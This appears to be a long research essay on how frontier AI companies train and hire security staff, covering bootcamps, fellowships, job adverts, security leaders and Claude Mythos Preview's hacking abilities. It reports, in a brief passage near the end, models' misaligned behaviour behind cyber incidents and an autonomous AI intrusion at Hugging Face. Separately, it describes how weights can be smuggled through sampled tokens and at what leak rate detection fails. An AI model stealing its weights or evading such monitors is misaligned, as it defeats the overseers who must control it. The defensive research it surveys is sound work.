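The organisers said they ran the Singapore course because ordinary security training does not cover the threats to frontier AI. They did not say that the London participants had learned too little. There seems to be no public account of what participants in either edition did afterwards, so we can't tell whether the organisers gave up on an approach that had failed or added a second audience to one that had worked. We also don't know whether anyone in Singapore changed jobs, or would have done so without the bootcamp. The London course ended 15 months ago, which is long enough for some participants to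 have moved into security jobs. If several did, that would count against the claim that short programmes cannot help to produce defenders. If none did, that would be weak evidence for the claim, since the course had a different aim.

Even good career records would not show which group is easier to train, because the security professionals started with years of relevant work and better contacts. A fairer test, which nobody seems to have tried, would give both groups the same problem before and after their course, such as finding the weak points in a company's plan for storing its model weights.

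Other organisers still teach security to newcomers. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* lasts two to six weeks, is free, and requires no security background. Each day participants study a type of weakness, usually through a famous attack, and then spend most of their time in a lab building a defence against it. For example, they study NotPetya, malicious software that spread rapidly through companies' networks in 2017, and learn to divide a network into small compartments so that an intruder can't move freely. The organisers expect graduates to be better at judging proposals for protecting AI systems and contributing to technical discussions. These aims are realistic for a few weeks' work and useful for people in research or policy. But the two-week syllabus includes only one day on detecting and responding to attackers, and part of another on incident response.

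### The Heron fellowship

Heron advises security professionals who want to work on AI risk. In December 2025 it helped run a conference for about 200 people in Tel Aviv, with speakers from universities, RAND and companies such as Meta and NVIDIA, according to AI Security Forum. That month it was also taking applications for its fellowship, which it ran with Apart Research, an organisation that trains people through AI safety research projects.

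The four-month fellowship was remote and part-time. *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a listing with AI-generated text, gives a commitment of 8 to 30 hours a week, which comes to about 140 to 520 hours in total. Fellows would work in small teams with expert advisers. They needed a strong background in security or cryptography but no experience with AI. A second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, gives three project areas: the security of AI infrastructure, attacks on models and defences against them, and technical tools for governing AI. Heron AI Security asked applicants to rank three projects and state their years of experience, but its application form set no minimum.

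Heron offered $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of a project, plus computing resources and conference travel. These payments could not replace a salary, since an engineer on $200,000 a year earns $2,000 in less than three working days, but fellows could keep a full-time job. This removes one of the main obstacles experienced defenders face in joining a full-time programme like MATS.

Heron wanted fellows to produce papers, open-source prototypes and technical reports, so it was asking people who often worked in operations to do AI security research. A paper would not show an employer that its author could handle an intrusion, but the author's earlier career might already have shown that. The fellowship would add evidence that the person understood AI and could work on it with others.

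Neither Heron nor Apart seems to have published the number of fellows, a list of completed projects or where the fellows went next. If the teams started in January 2026, they would have finished around May, and papers often take longer to appear. The lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence that the fellowship failed, but without them there is no way to show that it succeeded.

In a funding appeal, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*, Apart counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations across its wider work, without separating security from other subjects. One former fellow, Zainab Ali Majid, moved from digital forensics, the investigation of computers for evidence of crimes or breaches, to founding an AI security company called Asymmetric Security. She credits Apart with starting her work in the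 field. Apart chose its successes for the appeal, but her career is an example of a fellowship helping someone with security experience move into AI.

### Retraining security professionals

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver makes a fuller case for recruiting people like these. Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, but the post gives a personal view based on what it calls a relatively shallow investigation. It concentrates on five problems, including protecting model weights, checking what large computing clusters are used for, and safely using AI systems that might be untrustworthy. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to these problems, equal to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. Mid-career security engineers from frontier companies, very large cloud companies or national security were among the scarcest people, and Chaver wanted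 to fund programmes to teach security engineers about AI risk.

If that estimate is roughly right, ten people from Singapore who moved into this work full time would have enlarged the field by about a fifth. A retraining programme could also be extremely selective. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a post by the founder of an Australian AI security company, puts the number of security professionals in the world at about five million, and one in 10,000 of them would be 500 people.

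Security professionals may be harder to persuade than to teach. The same post describes them as tired of AI after more than a decade of overhyped products. According to the post, their employers pay for training that helps with regulation or protects the company's reputation, and those who become worried about advanced AI often can't see what job to look for next. These obstacles are plausible, though the founder sells a course on AI security and so has an interest in presenting training as the answer. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They came from fields such as law, policy and technology, and security professionals may have an easier time because their skills are in demand. Still, someone could learn enough about AI in a few weeks and then spend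 much longer finding a suitable job.

The people who favour retraining are also closely connected. 80,000 Hours thanks both Chaver and Shulman for help with its guide, and Chaver sends readers to Heron for career advice. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently, although they probably know more about hiring in this small field than most outsiders.

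The choice between the two groups is less clear because Chaver's list of scarce skills also includes in-depth experience with the hardware and systems that run AI. An engineer who has spent years keeping a large cluster of AI chips running may be closer to what a frontier company needs than a security professional who has only audited office networks. A frontier company could retrain engineers who already know its systems, as the defence contractor in Libicki and colleagues' study did, and could let them practise on those systems under supervision, which a bootcamp with participants from many employers can't do.

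## Security tracks inside MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Fellows at MATS and Anthropic have published security research that frontier companies can use. Their work is the best evidence that fellowships can supply security expertise, at least if "expertise" includes research. MATS has a Systems Security track, and in January 2026 Anthropic was advertising a security version of its own fellowship. Neither has published a count of security fellows who went on to defend a company's systems.

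### Systems security at MATS

Fellows in the Systems Security track study the machines that AI runs on. According to MATS, they can work on protecting model weights, side channels (unintended signals such as a chip's radio emissions), the security of data centres and hardware supply chains, or ways to check how someone is using AI chips. After ten weeks they should have something concrete, such as a security audit, a prototype defence or a demonstration of an attack. MATS hopes that hardware makers, frontier companies' security teams and officials who enforce rules on computing power will use the results.

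MATS uses "real depth in systems or security work" to mean fluency in at least one of several areas, including security engineering, vulnerability research, cryptography, low-level software and chip security. Machine learning expertise is optional. Strong candidates have come from corporate and government security teams, chip design, embedded systems, cryptography research and hacking competitions. Most such people will have spent years learning their trade before they apply.

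Some mentors ask for less. Earlier in 2026, MATS told applicants to the side-channel stream that they did not need hardware experience if they would work hard, learn fast and show other signs of exceptional ability. They did need to have trained or fine-tuned a language model, to understand basic electronics, and to have written a research paper, even if only for a class. A good physics graduate with an interest in AI could meet those conditions. The mentors offered two to four hours a week of joint work plus a one-hour check-in, which is a lot of help for a research fellowship.

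Another stream gives fellows records of real intrusions, which are usually private. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* describes a project with Zainab Ali Majid's company, which responds to intrusions and has kept data from them. Fellows use the data to build realistic tests of how well AI models handle security incidents. They must have experience testing AI models, and preferably a year of software engineering, but they don't need a security background. Fellows could learn a good deal about incident response if they have to work out what a good response would have been in each case. But they would not practise stopping an intruder, because the incidents are over and their job is to test models.

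The SL5 Task Force, the group behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, offered the stream closest to security engineering. It planned to build a prototype level 5 data centre with frontier companies in 2026. Fellows would talk to the team every day and might work alongside its engineers in its offices one or more days a week. People who build a prototype face many of the same design decisions as a company's own security engineers, although no customers depend on the result. The task force wanted strong engineers who hoped to lead teams, so its stream too built on existing skill. The cohort's main programme ended on 4 December 2026, too recently to judge the results.

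### Anthropic's fellows and the company's own systems

Anthropic's programme began as a six-month pilot, planned for 10 to 15 fellows doing AI safety research. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic offered places in AI security to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". Applicants had to be fluent in Python and free to work full time. Anthropic did not sponsor visas, so fellows had to have or obtain their own right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, advertised the January 2027 cohort to students about to graduate, and told them they needed no doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers.

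Beginners may apply, but they will compete with people who have done security work. Anthropic said strong candidates might have tested clients' defences, won bug bounties, or reported flaws listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It has not published how many of its security fellows had no such experience.

The pay should make it easier to attract skilled people. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. This is 2.6 times MATS's stipend, although MATS also provides housing and meals. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Possible mentors include Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks against AI models, and Keri Warr, who worked on two of the studies described below.

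The fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper, and they mostly use what Anthropic calls "external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. Fellows who work this way don't need access to the servers that hold Claude's weights or to Anthropic's network logs. They therefore can't learn which of the company's alarms are usually harmless, trace an intruder through its systems, or discover that a new control is stopping colleagues from doing their jobs.

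Anthropic does not explain the rule, but it has obvious advantages, however talented the fellows are. Every extra person with access to the weights might steal them, or an attacker might take over that person's account. Fellows are also supposed to publish, and a paper about weaknesses in Anthropic's real defences would help attackers.

Fellows' security research can still reach a production system. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic calls it a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, which apply to its more dangerous models. The method protects the model's behaviour rather than the computers it runs on.

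### Catching a server that leaks its weights

MATS fellows and Keri Warr have also worked on the theft of model weights. The servers that hold a company's weights have to send text to paying customers, so an attacker who controlled one could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, looked for a way to detect this theft or, failing that, to make it very slow.

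A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it calculates how likely every option is, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a second, trusted computer can repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have picked. The two computers sometimes pick different tokens even when nothing is wrong, because tiny differences in rounding can change a close choice. In these experiments, this ambiguity affected only about 2 percent of tokens.

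This limits how much information the attacker can send. If the trusted computer would accept only one token at some point in the answer, the attacker can't send any information there. If it would accept two, the choice between them carries one bit. In general, a choice among *n* acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ *n* bits. If 20 positions in a 1,000-token answer allow two options each and the rest allow only one, the attacker can smuggle out at most 20 bits.

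Rinberg and colleagues tested the idea with 500 prompts from real conversations and four models that anyone can download, with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, they cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. An attacker who could have copied a one-terabyte model in about a day would then need more than 200 days. They report a false alarm rate of below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If these are rates per token, a 1 percent rate would produce an average of five false alarms in a 500-token answer, and a 0.01 percent rate would produce one in every 20 such answers.

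The result also assumes that the attacker has no other way out, such as the side channels that other MATS fellows study. It assumes too that the attacker cannot compromise the trusted computer or the logs, or predict which answers the company will check. Rinberg and colleagues accept that a company would need other defences. They thank one person for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", so someone has apparently tried it outside the laboratory.

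They left each security team to decide how much suspicious evidence should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), from another MATS project, addresses that problem. Depending on the model, 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a company that investigated every mismatch would be overwhelmed. The researchers instead kept a running score that starts at 1. It can rise when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and otherwise falls or stays the same. They set the rules so that an honest server's score has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, which triggers the alarm. They allowed another 0.5 percent for the chance that they had misjudged how often honest servers produce such mismatches. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 percent,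 however long the company watches, provided that its prompts and software stay much the same.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the score on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers per model. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the score detected the attack in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and produced no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seeds could make the changes look more like rounding errors. The score detected every such attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token from one model, but none that leaked 0.030 from another. At that rate, an attacker would need a very long time to steal a large model, but not to steal a small secret such as a password.

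For comparison, they also tested the 2025 method by having it raise an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous. It missed every attack by someone who did not know the seeds and raised a false alarm in every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended using it this way, so the comparison is a little harsh.

The 2026 study also helps show what fellows can't do from outside a company. Honest mismatches varied so much across models and the software running them that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues advise calibrating the score separately for every deployment. Fellows can invent the method on public models, but only people with access to the company's production systems can calibrate it, keep it working when engineers change the software, and decide what to do when it raises an alarm.

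At least some of these fellows were already researchers. Roy Rinberg was at Harvard, and Mateusz Kowalczyk was at NASK, a Polish national research institute. MATS helped them apply their skills to a problem frontier companies have, with a mentor who knew it from inside one of them.

### Smart contracts and ordinary bugs

Two other fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, have studied what AI models can do as attackers. Anthropic names Carlini and Alwin Peng as their mentors. Their team tested models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold and move money without human involvement. A flaw in a contract may let someone take the money, so researchers can measure the damage in dollars. The team collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025, then gave AI models up to an hour to find the flaw in each one and exploit it on a simulated copy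 of the blockchain. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550 million in simulated money.

The models might have read about the older thefts during training, so the team looked separately at thefts that happened after training. Three models succeeded in 19 of these cases, or 56 percent, and took up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that total, so it is a poor guide to the amount taken from a typical contract.

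The team then tested the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476. The team couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one flawed contract, and four days after the discovery an attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000.

Anthropic kept using the fellows' benchmark to measure its models. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated it with 12 thefts reported in 2026 and found that Mythos Preview could exploit all 12 contracts, for $35 million in simulated money. A company needs this kind of measurement to decide how cautiously to release a model, and fellows had built the original benchmark without working on Anthropic's internal systems.

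In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), MATS fellow Muhammad Maaz, with DeVoe and other colleagues, had an AI agent look for bugs in ordinary software by working out rules that a program should obey and searching for inputs that broke them. For example, one function in NumPy, a popular numerical library, should never have returned a negative number but sometimes did. The agent examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports for about $5,500. Two of the authors checked 50 random reports from the better-scoring ones and judged 56 percent valid and 32 percent worth reporting. Maintainers accepted fixes for three of the five bugs the team reported.

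Most of the bugs the team described were not security flaws, so this study is weaker evidence about security expertise than the others, but it shows why knowledge of a particular system is useful. The two reviewers often disagreed at first and acknowledged that a proper verdict would require expertise in each package. In one case, the maintainers replied that the supposed bug was intentional.

### Where the fellows go next

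Anthropic's career figures are good, but they cover the whole programme. In January 2026 it said that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40 percent had received full-time offers. By May it had limited the first figure to one earlier cohort and changed the second to 25 to 50 percent. In the autumn it reported that over 65 percent of fellows had published work and over 35 percent of those from past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety. The lower figures don't necessarily mean the programme became less effective, because they cover different groups and recent fellows have had less time to publish.

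If the 35 percent applied to all 200 fellows, about 70 people would have joined the company. Anthropic has not published separate figures for security fellows or their jobs, so outsiders can't tell how many of those hired, if any, defend its networks. Even a few would matter to the claim about operations if they had arrived without security experience.

Xiao evidently went on doing security research with Anthropic after her security project. She co-authored Cheng and colleagues' update and is the first author of *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of flaws that vendors have disclosed but many users have not yet repaired. Her later work is a success for the fellowship, though specifically as a source of researchers.

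Both programmes offer people who already know security a way into AI, and MATS mostly selects for such people. For beginners, the programmes probably lead to operations only through a later job. A fellowship gives them a mentor's reference, but they still have to learn operations at work. A company that hires a fellow can give them the access it withheld during the fellowship, and experienced colleagues can then teach them to defend its systems.

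Anthropic could test whether this division is necessary. It could vet a few fellows as it would new employees and have them spend their last month or two with its security team, starting with systems that hold nothing very valuable. The companies in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' study gave students similar access to their operations centres. These placements would take up experienced defenders' time and add some insider risk, and the fellows might have little they could publish. But Anthropic would learn whether a fellowship can start to train someone in operations at a frontier company, which it can't learn from fellows who work on external infrastructure.

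## How frontier AI companies hired their security staff

80,000 Hours collects many of AI companies' job adverts on a job board for people seeking high-impact careers. One analysis counted the skill tags that 80,000 Hours had assigned to 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies on the board between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies had posted 645 of them, of which 314 (48.7 percent) had the information security tag and 239 (37.1 percent) had the research tag. About 12 percent of the vacancies from all other employers, including universities, governments and charities, had the security tag. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645, but 45.5 percent of its vacancies had the security tag, so it didn't distort the result much.

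A vacancy could have several tags. Only 52 of the companies' 314 security vacancies, about one in six, also had the research tag, while 129 had the software engineering tag. At universities, 32 of 45 security vacancies had the research tag. Fellowships have mostly trained researchers, but these figures suggest that the companies mostly wanted people to build and run defences. The figures are a rough guide, because the tags record only the main skills for each job.

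Across all types of employer, only 6 percent of the 349 vacancies with leadership titles such as chief, head or director had the security tag, which is about 21 jobs in three years. However, employers often fill such posts without advertising, and counting by job title would have missed a "lead" who manages several teams.

The number of postings can differ from the number of hires, because a company may hire three people through one advert, post the same job twice, or leave a job unfilled. 80,000 Hours also lists only the jobs it considers important, and would have had little reason to include most of the companies' vacancies in sales or ordinary product engineering. Security jobs therefore probably make up well below half of all the jobs these companies advertise.

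### What the adverts ask for

Anthropic wants senior engineers who can work with little supervision. Its *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) describes a job that may include designing systems to protect model weights and controlling which machines and people can use them. Candidates need at least eight years of software engineering, deep security expertise and experience leading complex security projects. *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) sets the same minimum for someone who will judge how likely and how serious each security risk is, and recommend what to fix first. Anthropic wants its *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* to have eight years of experience in investigations, including five years of interviewing people.

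OpenAI asks for ten years' experience for its *Global Detection and Response Lead*, who runs the teams that watch for intruders and respond to them. It asks for five years for its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, a job open to mid-level candidates.

Some adverts don't specify how many years of experience applicants need. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) calls for experience securing employees' computers, and OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* calls for hands-on experience detecting attackers or responding to intrusions. Someone who had learned quickly in two or three years at a bank might have a chance at either job, but a fellow who had only done research would have little proof of such experience.

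Google DeepMind's adverts are more open to researchers. Applicants for *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) can have five years in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models, instead of five years of attacking ordinary systems. Someone could gain much of that experience during a doctorate and a fellowship without ever defending a network. For *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026), the company wants five years of software engineering but only two of security and privacy, and prefers people who have published AI research.

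DeepMind can specialise partly because it belongs to Google. DeepMind's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* explains that the team works with Google on conventional infrastructure protection, so it can concentrate on attacks specific to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have no parent company with a large security department, so they have to hire more of their conventional security staff themselves.

| Job | Experience | Certificate | Clearance | AI knowledge | Annual pay |
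|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software security | 8 years | None | None | None required | $405,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic, risk engineering | 8 years | None | None | Building tools with language models preferred | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic, corporate security | Hands-on, no number | None | None | Building tools with language models preferred | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic, insider risk | 8 years | Fraud examiner, optional | None | Optional | $245,000–305,000 |
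| OpenAI, detection and response lead | 10 years | None | Top Secret, or able to get it | None required | $347,000–490,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI, insider threats | 5 years | None | None | None required | $266,000–385,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI, detection and response | Hands-on, no number | None | None | Comfort with AI tools | $293,000–385,000 plus equity |
| Google DeepMind, red team | 5 years | None | None | Experience of attacking AI models required | $174,000–253,000 plus bonus and equity |
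| Google DeepMind, research engineering | 5 years in software, 2 in security | None | None | AI publications preferred | $174,000–252,000 plus equity |

None of the nine adverts mentions the CISSP or the OSCP. The only certificate they mention is the fraud examiner's credential, which Anthropic treats as a bonus. OpenAI tells applicants for a security compliance job, where certificates might seem most useful, that it requires no specific certificate or degree.

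Security clearances matter for a few jobs that involve the government. For a job managing classified work, OpenAI requires at least five years of industrial security experience and an active clearance for Top Secret and specially restricted intelligence material. Anthropic lists a Top Secret clearance as a bonus in an advert for a job investigating people who threaten or misuse its systems.

Frontier AI companies other than DeepMind mostly treat AI knowledge as optional for security staff. Anthropic tells applicants for insider risk investigator roles that they don't need previous experience in AI. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks security professionals can pick up what they need to know about AI. DeepMind is a reasonable exception because its red team attacks AI models themselves.

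Nine adverts are a small sample, and the companies may find junior staff in other ways, such as internships. Employers also tend to describe their ideal candidate in adverts, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. Its insider risk advert exists in two versions. Anthropic asked for at least eight years of experience in one, but for five to eight years, and at least a year or two in the private sector, in the version that another job site copied. Neither version is dated, so Anthropic may have relaxed its requirements or tightened them.

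### Where the security chiefs came from

Nearly all the people in charge of security at these companies had built their reputations elsewhere. Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first chief information security officer in April 2023, after more than a decade at Google. According to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, his last job there was protecting the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser from persistent, sophisticated attackers. Vitaly Gudanets later replaced him, and Clinton became his deputy. Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets had spent nearly four years as Netflix's security chief and, before that, over a decade at Google. Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, oversees their work. He joined from the payments company Stripe and had previously held senior engineering jobs at Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Oracle.

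Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security employee, according to Storyboard18, and later became its security chief. In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey to share the position with him, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). Stuckey had run security at Palantir, a data analytics company. Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies* describes his background as digital forensics and incident response in commercial and government jobs. Knight had moved to OpenAI's security products by the time of Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, and he announced in January 2026 that he was leaving.

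Google DeepMind's security leaders have had similarly long careers. Ben Laurie, an early head of security, was a veteran Google engineer who said he had been programming for more than 30 years, according to Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security*. Vijay Bolina was the company's security chief from December 2019 to August 2025. The Org's *Vijay B* lists earlier jobs at Mandiant, which investigates intrusions, and Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor. John Flynn has been vice president of security since May 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* reports that he managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011, then held senior security posts at Facebook, Uber and Amazon.

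Clinton, Gudanets, Laurie and Flynn had all worked at Google, which Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended in 2019 as a place to train, though all four were there long before that. Their careers show that a frontier company can fill its top security posts from ordinary industry if it can persuade the right people to move. They are weak evidence of what fellowships could do for junior staff, because any large company wants an experienced person to run its security, and someone who finished a fellowship in 2025 would hardly be ready for such a job yet.

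The AI safety community has also supplied some security staff. Jeffrey Ladish, who discussed Zabel and Muehlhauser's advice with them in 2019, was on Anthropic's security team by 2022. He had worked as a security engineer at the software company Concur, led security at a cryptocurrency company and started his own consultancy. He had also spent a couple of years exploring catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Ladish is a good example of the mission-motivated expert Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped to see more of, but he learned security at work, so his career is not evidence that a research fellowship can produce such experts.

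### Persuading, judging and trusting recruits

Frontier companies can usually outbid other employers. The recruitment site Fast AI Jobs, which carries a copy of Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026), gives a median of $210,000 for 112 security engineering salaries on the site. Anthropic offered $320,000 for that job, about one and a half times the median, and offers at least $405,000 for the staff-level version. The site covers AI jobs, so the comparison may understate how much more Anthropic pays than a bank or a hospital would. DeepMind's salaries are close to the median before bonuses and equity.

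These salaries make it hard for smaller organisations to compete for staff. Open Philanthropy's 2023 biosecurity vacancy paid less than half of what Anthropic now offers security engineers. A standards group or AI safety charity that wants an engineer with eight years' experience now has to rely heavily on the appeal of its mission.

Anthropic requires a "passion for AI safety" in its two staff-level adverts. It also asks applicants for the insider risk job to explain why they want to work there, and says it values the answer highly. Applicants can easily claim enthusiasm for a job that pays $400,000, but someone who had taken a week's leave for the Singapore bootcamp, or spent evenings on a Heron project, would have better evidence of it. Short programmes can therefore help security professionals get through a company's selection even if they teach no new defensive skills. A company can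 also teach people about AI risk after hiring them, and is well placed to do so because newcomers can talk to the researchers who study it.

Recognising skill is harder for an employer with no security experts, as Open Philanthropy found in 2018. A company making its first security hire has nobody to conduct a technical interview, so a long career at Google or Palantir is reassuring. Once the company has experts, they can choose their own colleagues. Anthropic expects its staff-level software security engineers to contribute to hiring and to mentor others. It wanted candidates for an engineering manager's job to have at least four years' experience managing security teams and five years of hands-on work.

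Smaller AI safety organisations are still learning how to assess experienced candidates. In recent interviews, several experienced professionals trying to enter the field said that some of their interviewers were new to assessing people from their profession, and that some had relied heavily on AI-written questions. One organisation found that people with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. In a security work trial, a candidate might look for weaknesses in a plan for a small office network, but the organisation would need an expert to mark the work.

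The AI Security Forum, which holds events for people in AI, security and policy, is one place to find such experts. The Forum lists Clinton, Bolina, Sella Nevo of RAND, and Wim van der Schoot, a security engineer at Anthropic, among its advisers. Its Tel Aviv conference in December 2025 took place during CyberWeek, so security professionals in the city for other events could easily attend. Topics included model weights, supply chains and ways of controlling AI systems, and the speakers included an investor and a grantmaker. A security engineer could learn there what worries AI researchers, and a researcher could meet someone who had handled real intrusions. But the Forum listed no speaker from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for that event. It also doesn't seem to have published how many people found jobs through its events, so it is hard to tell whether they lead to hiring.

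Trust becomes more important as the job gets closer to the model weights. A defender needs to read logs, open restricted systems and sometimes inspect colleagues' activity, and someone with those permissions could do a lot of damage. OpenAI runs background checks and wants "unimpeachable integrity" in the person who leads detection and response. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people to look for insiders who abuse their access. Anthropic's investigator analyses records of employees' activity and interviews them when something looks wrong.

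Companies also prefer experienced people because years of responsible work elsewhere are evidence of character as well as skill. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for four months can offer some of the same evidence, but a company that would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person will often wait for someone with a longer record. Applicants have reported this attitude among AI safety organisations generally. It is easier to defend in security, where the wrong person might steal the model.

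### A shortage of people or a lack of priority

The companies' own choices may have limited their security more than any shortage of staff. OpenAI started in 2015 and hired its first security employee in 2020. Anthropic started in 2021 and had a security team by 2022, but no chief information security officer until 2023. Throughout this period, many experienced defenders worked at Google and other companies near both offices. But OpenAI had less worth stealing when it was a small laboratory that published much of its research, and it hired that first employee as it was preparing to release GPT-3 and sell access to its models.

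The adverts offer some support for this view. OpenAI says its security organisation exists to protect people, products and users "without slowing progress", and lists "enabling researchers" among the security team's principles. That is a reasonable aim, since staff do find ways around controls that stop them working. But the changes Brianna Rosen thought both companies needed included isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach, which would almost certainly slow progress somewhere. Even an experienced security engineer who accepts OpenAI's terms may be unable to insist on such changes.

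In 2026, Anthropic was still telling applicants for both staff-level jobs that the work was "largely greenfield", meaning they would design much of it from scratch. It was by then a large company with some of the world's most capable models. The wording alone doesn't show why so much remained to be designed. Anthropic may have put the work off, been unable to hire enough people to do it, or outgrown systems that used to be adequate.

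Anthropic has also put security ahead of speed for a time. After several cyber incidents involving its models, it stopped testing them and later resumed under new security rules, according to *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026). Anthropic blamed the incidents on misaligned behaviour by the models as well as security faults. Managers can stop a test without hiring anyone, which suggests that some improvements depend mainly on their willingness to accept delay. But managers still need staff who can write sound rules and notice when someone breaks them.

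DeepMind is a useful comparison because it can call on Google's large and experienced security department. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic judged that no frontier developer was protected against the most sophisticated state attacks. Anthropic is a competitor, and DeepMind could be much better protected than the other companies and still be vulnerable to these attacks. But the judgement is some evidence that a large supply of good defenders isn't enough, either because the problem is extremely hard or because even Google won't do what is needed to solve it.

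However, companies advertise hundreds of security jobs and pay $400,000 for an engineer, which is good evidence that they care about security. When Gudanets joined, The Stack reported that Anthropic was hiring widely, including for incident response and cloud security. The company first published its advert for staff-level software security engineers in February 2026 and still had it open in late August. Anthropic takes applications continuously and may have hired several people from that advert, but the advert may also have stayed open for six months because suitable people were hard to find.

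Many long vacancies at a company would suggest that it has too few security staff, while a full team whose recommendations leaders often reject would suggest that it has other priorities. Outsiders don't know how long security jobs stay empty or how often leaders reject these recommendations at any of the three companies.

Past priorities can also cause a shortage later. If OpenAI had built a security team in 2017 and hired a few beginners each year, some of them would now have the eight years' experience that Anthropic asks for. Companies that advertise mainly for senior staff today are again leaving that training to someone else. This is understandable, because experienced people can start useful work immediately and the companies think they have little time. But a company with dozens of experienced defenders could have a few of them supervise juniors, and former fellows would be reasonable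 candidates for those junior jobs.

To the extent that priorities are the constraint, fellowships and other training will do little until leaders agree to slower work or tighter access. Security staff can try to persuade them. Anthropic gives its risk engineers a direct say in decisions at the level of its security chief, and expects them to argue for what to fix now and what can wait. That is a lot of influence for an engineer, and someone who has already run security projects elsewhere is more likely to win the argument than someone who has just finished a fellowship.

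## Claude Mythos Preview and the value of experience

Most security jobs that frontier companies advertise require at least five years of experience. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that can do in hours some of what people spend those years learning to do. A newcomer with such a model might need much less training to be useful to a frontier company. How much less depends on which parts of security work the model can take over, and on whether the newcomer can tell when it is wrong.

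### What Mythos did

Anthropic's staff tested Mythos mainly on flaws that nobody had reported before, because it could not have memorised those during training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and thousands that they believed to be serious. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Searching OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

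Mythos was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, while Mythos produced 181. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these attacks alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out attacks that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, according to the institute's evaluation, quoted by OODA Loop. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute also found Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Other models may have passed that limit quickly. In July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion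 by an autonomous AI system, which turned out to involve models that OpenAI was testing with weakened safeguards, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026).

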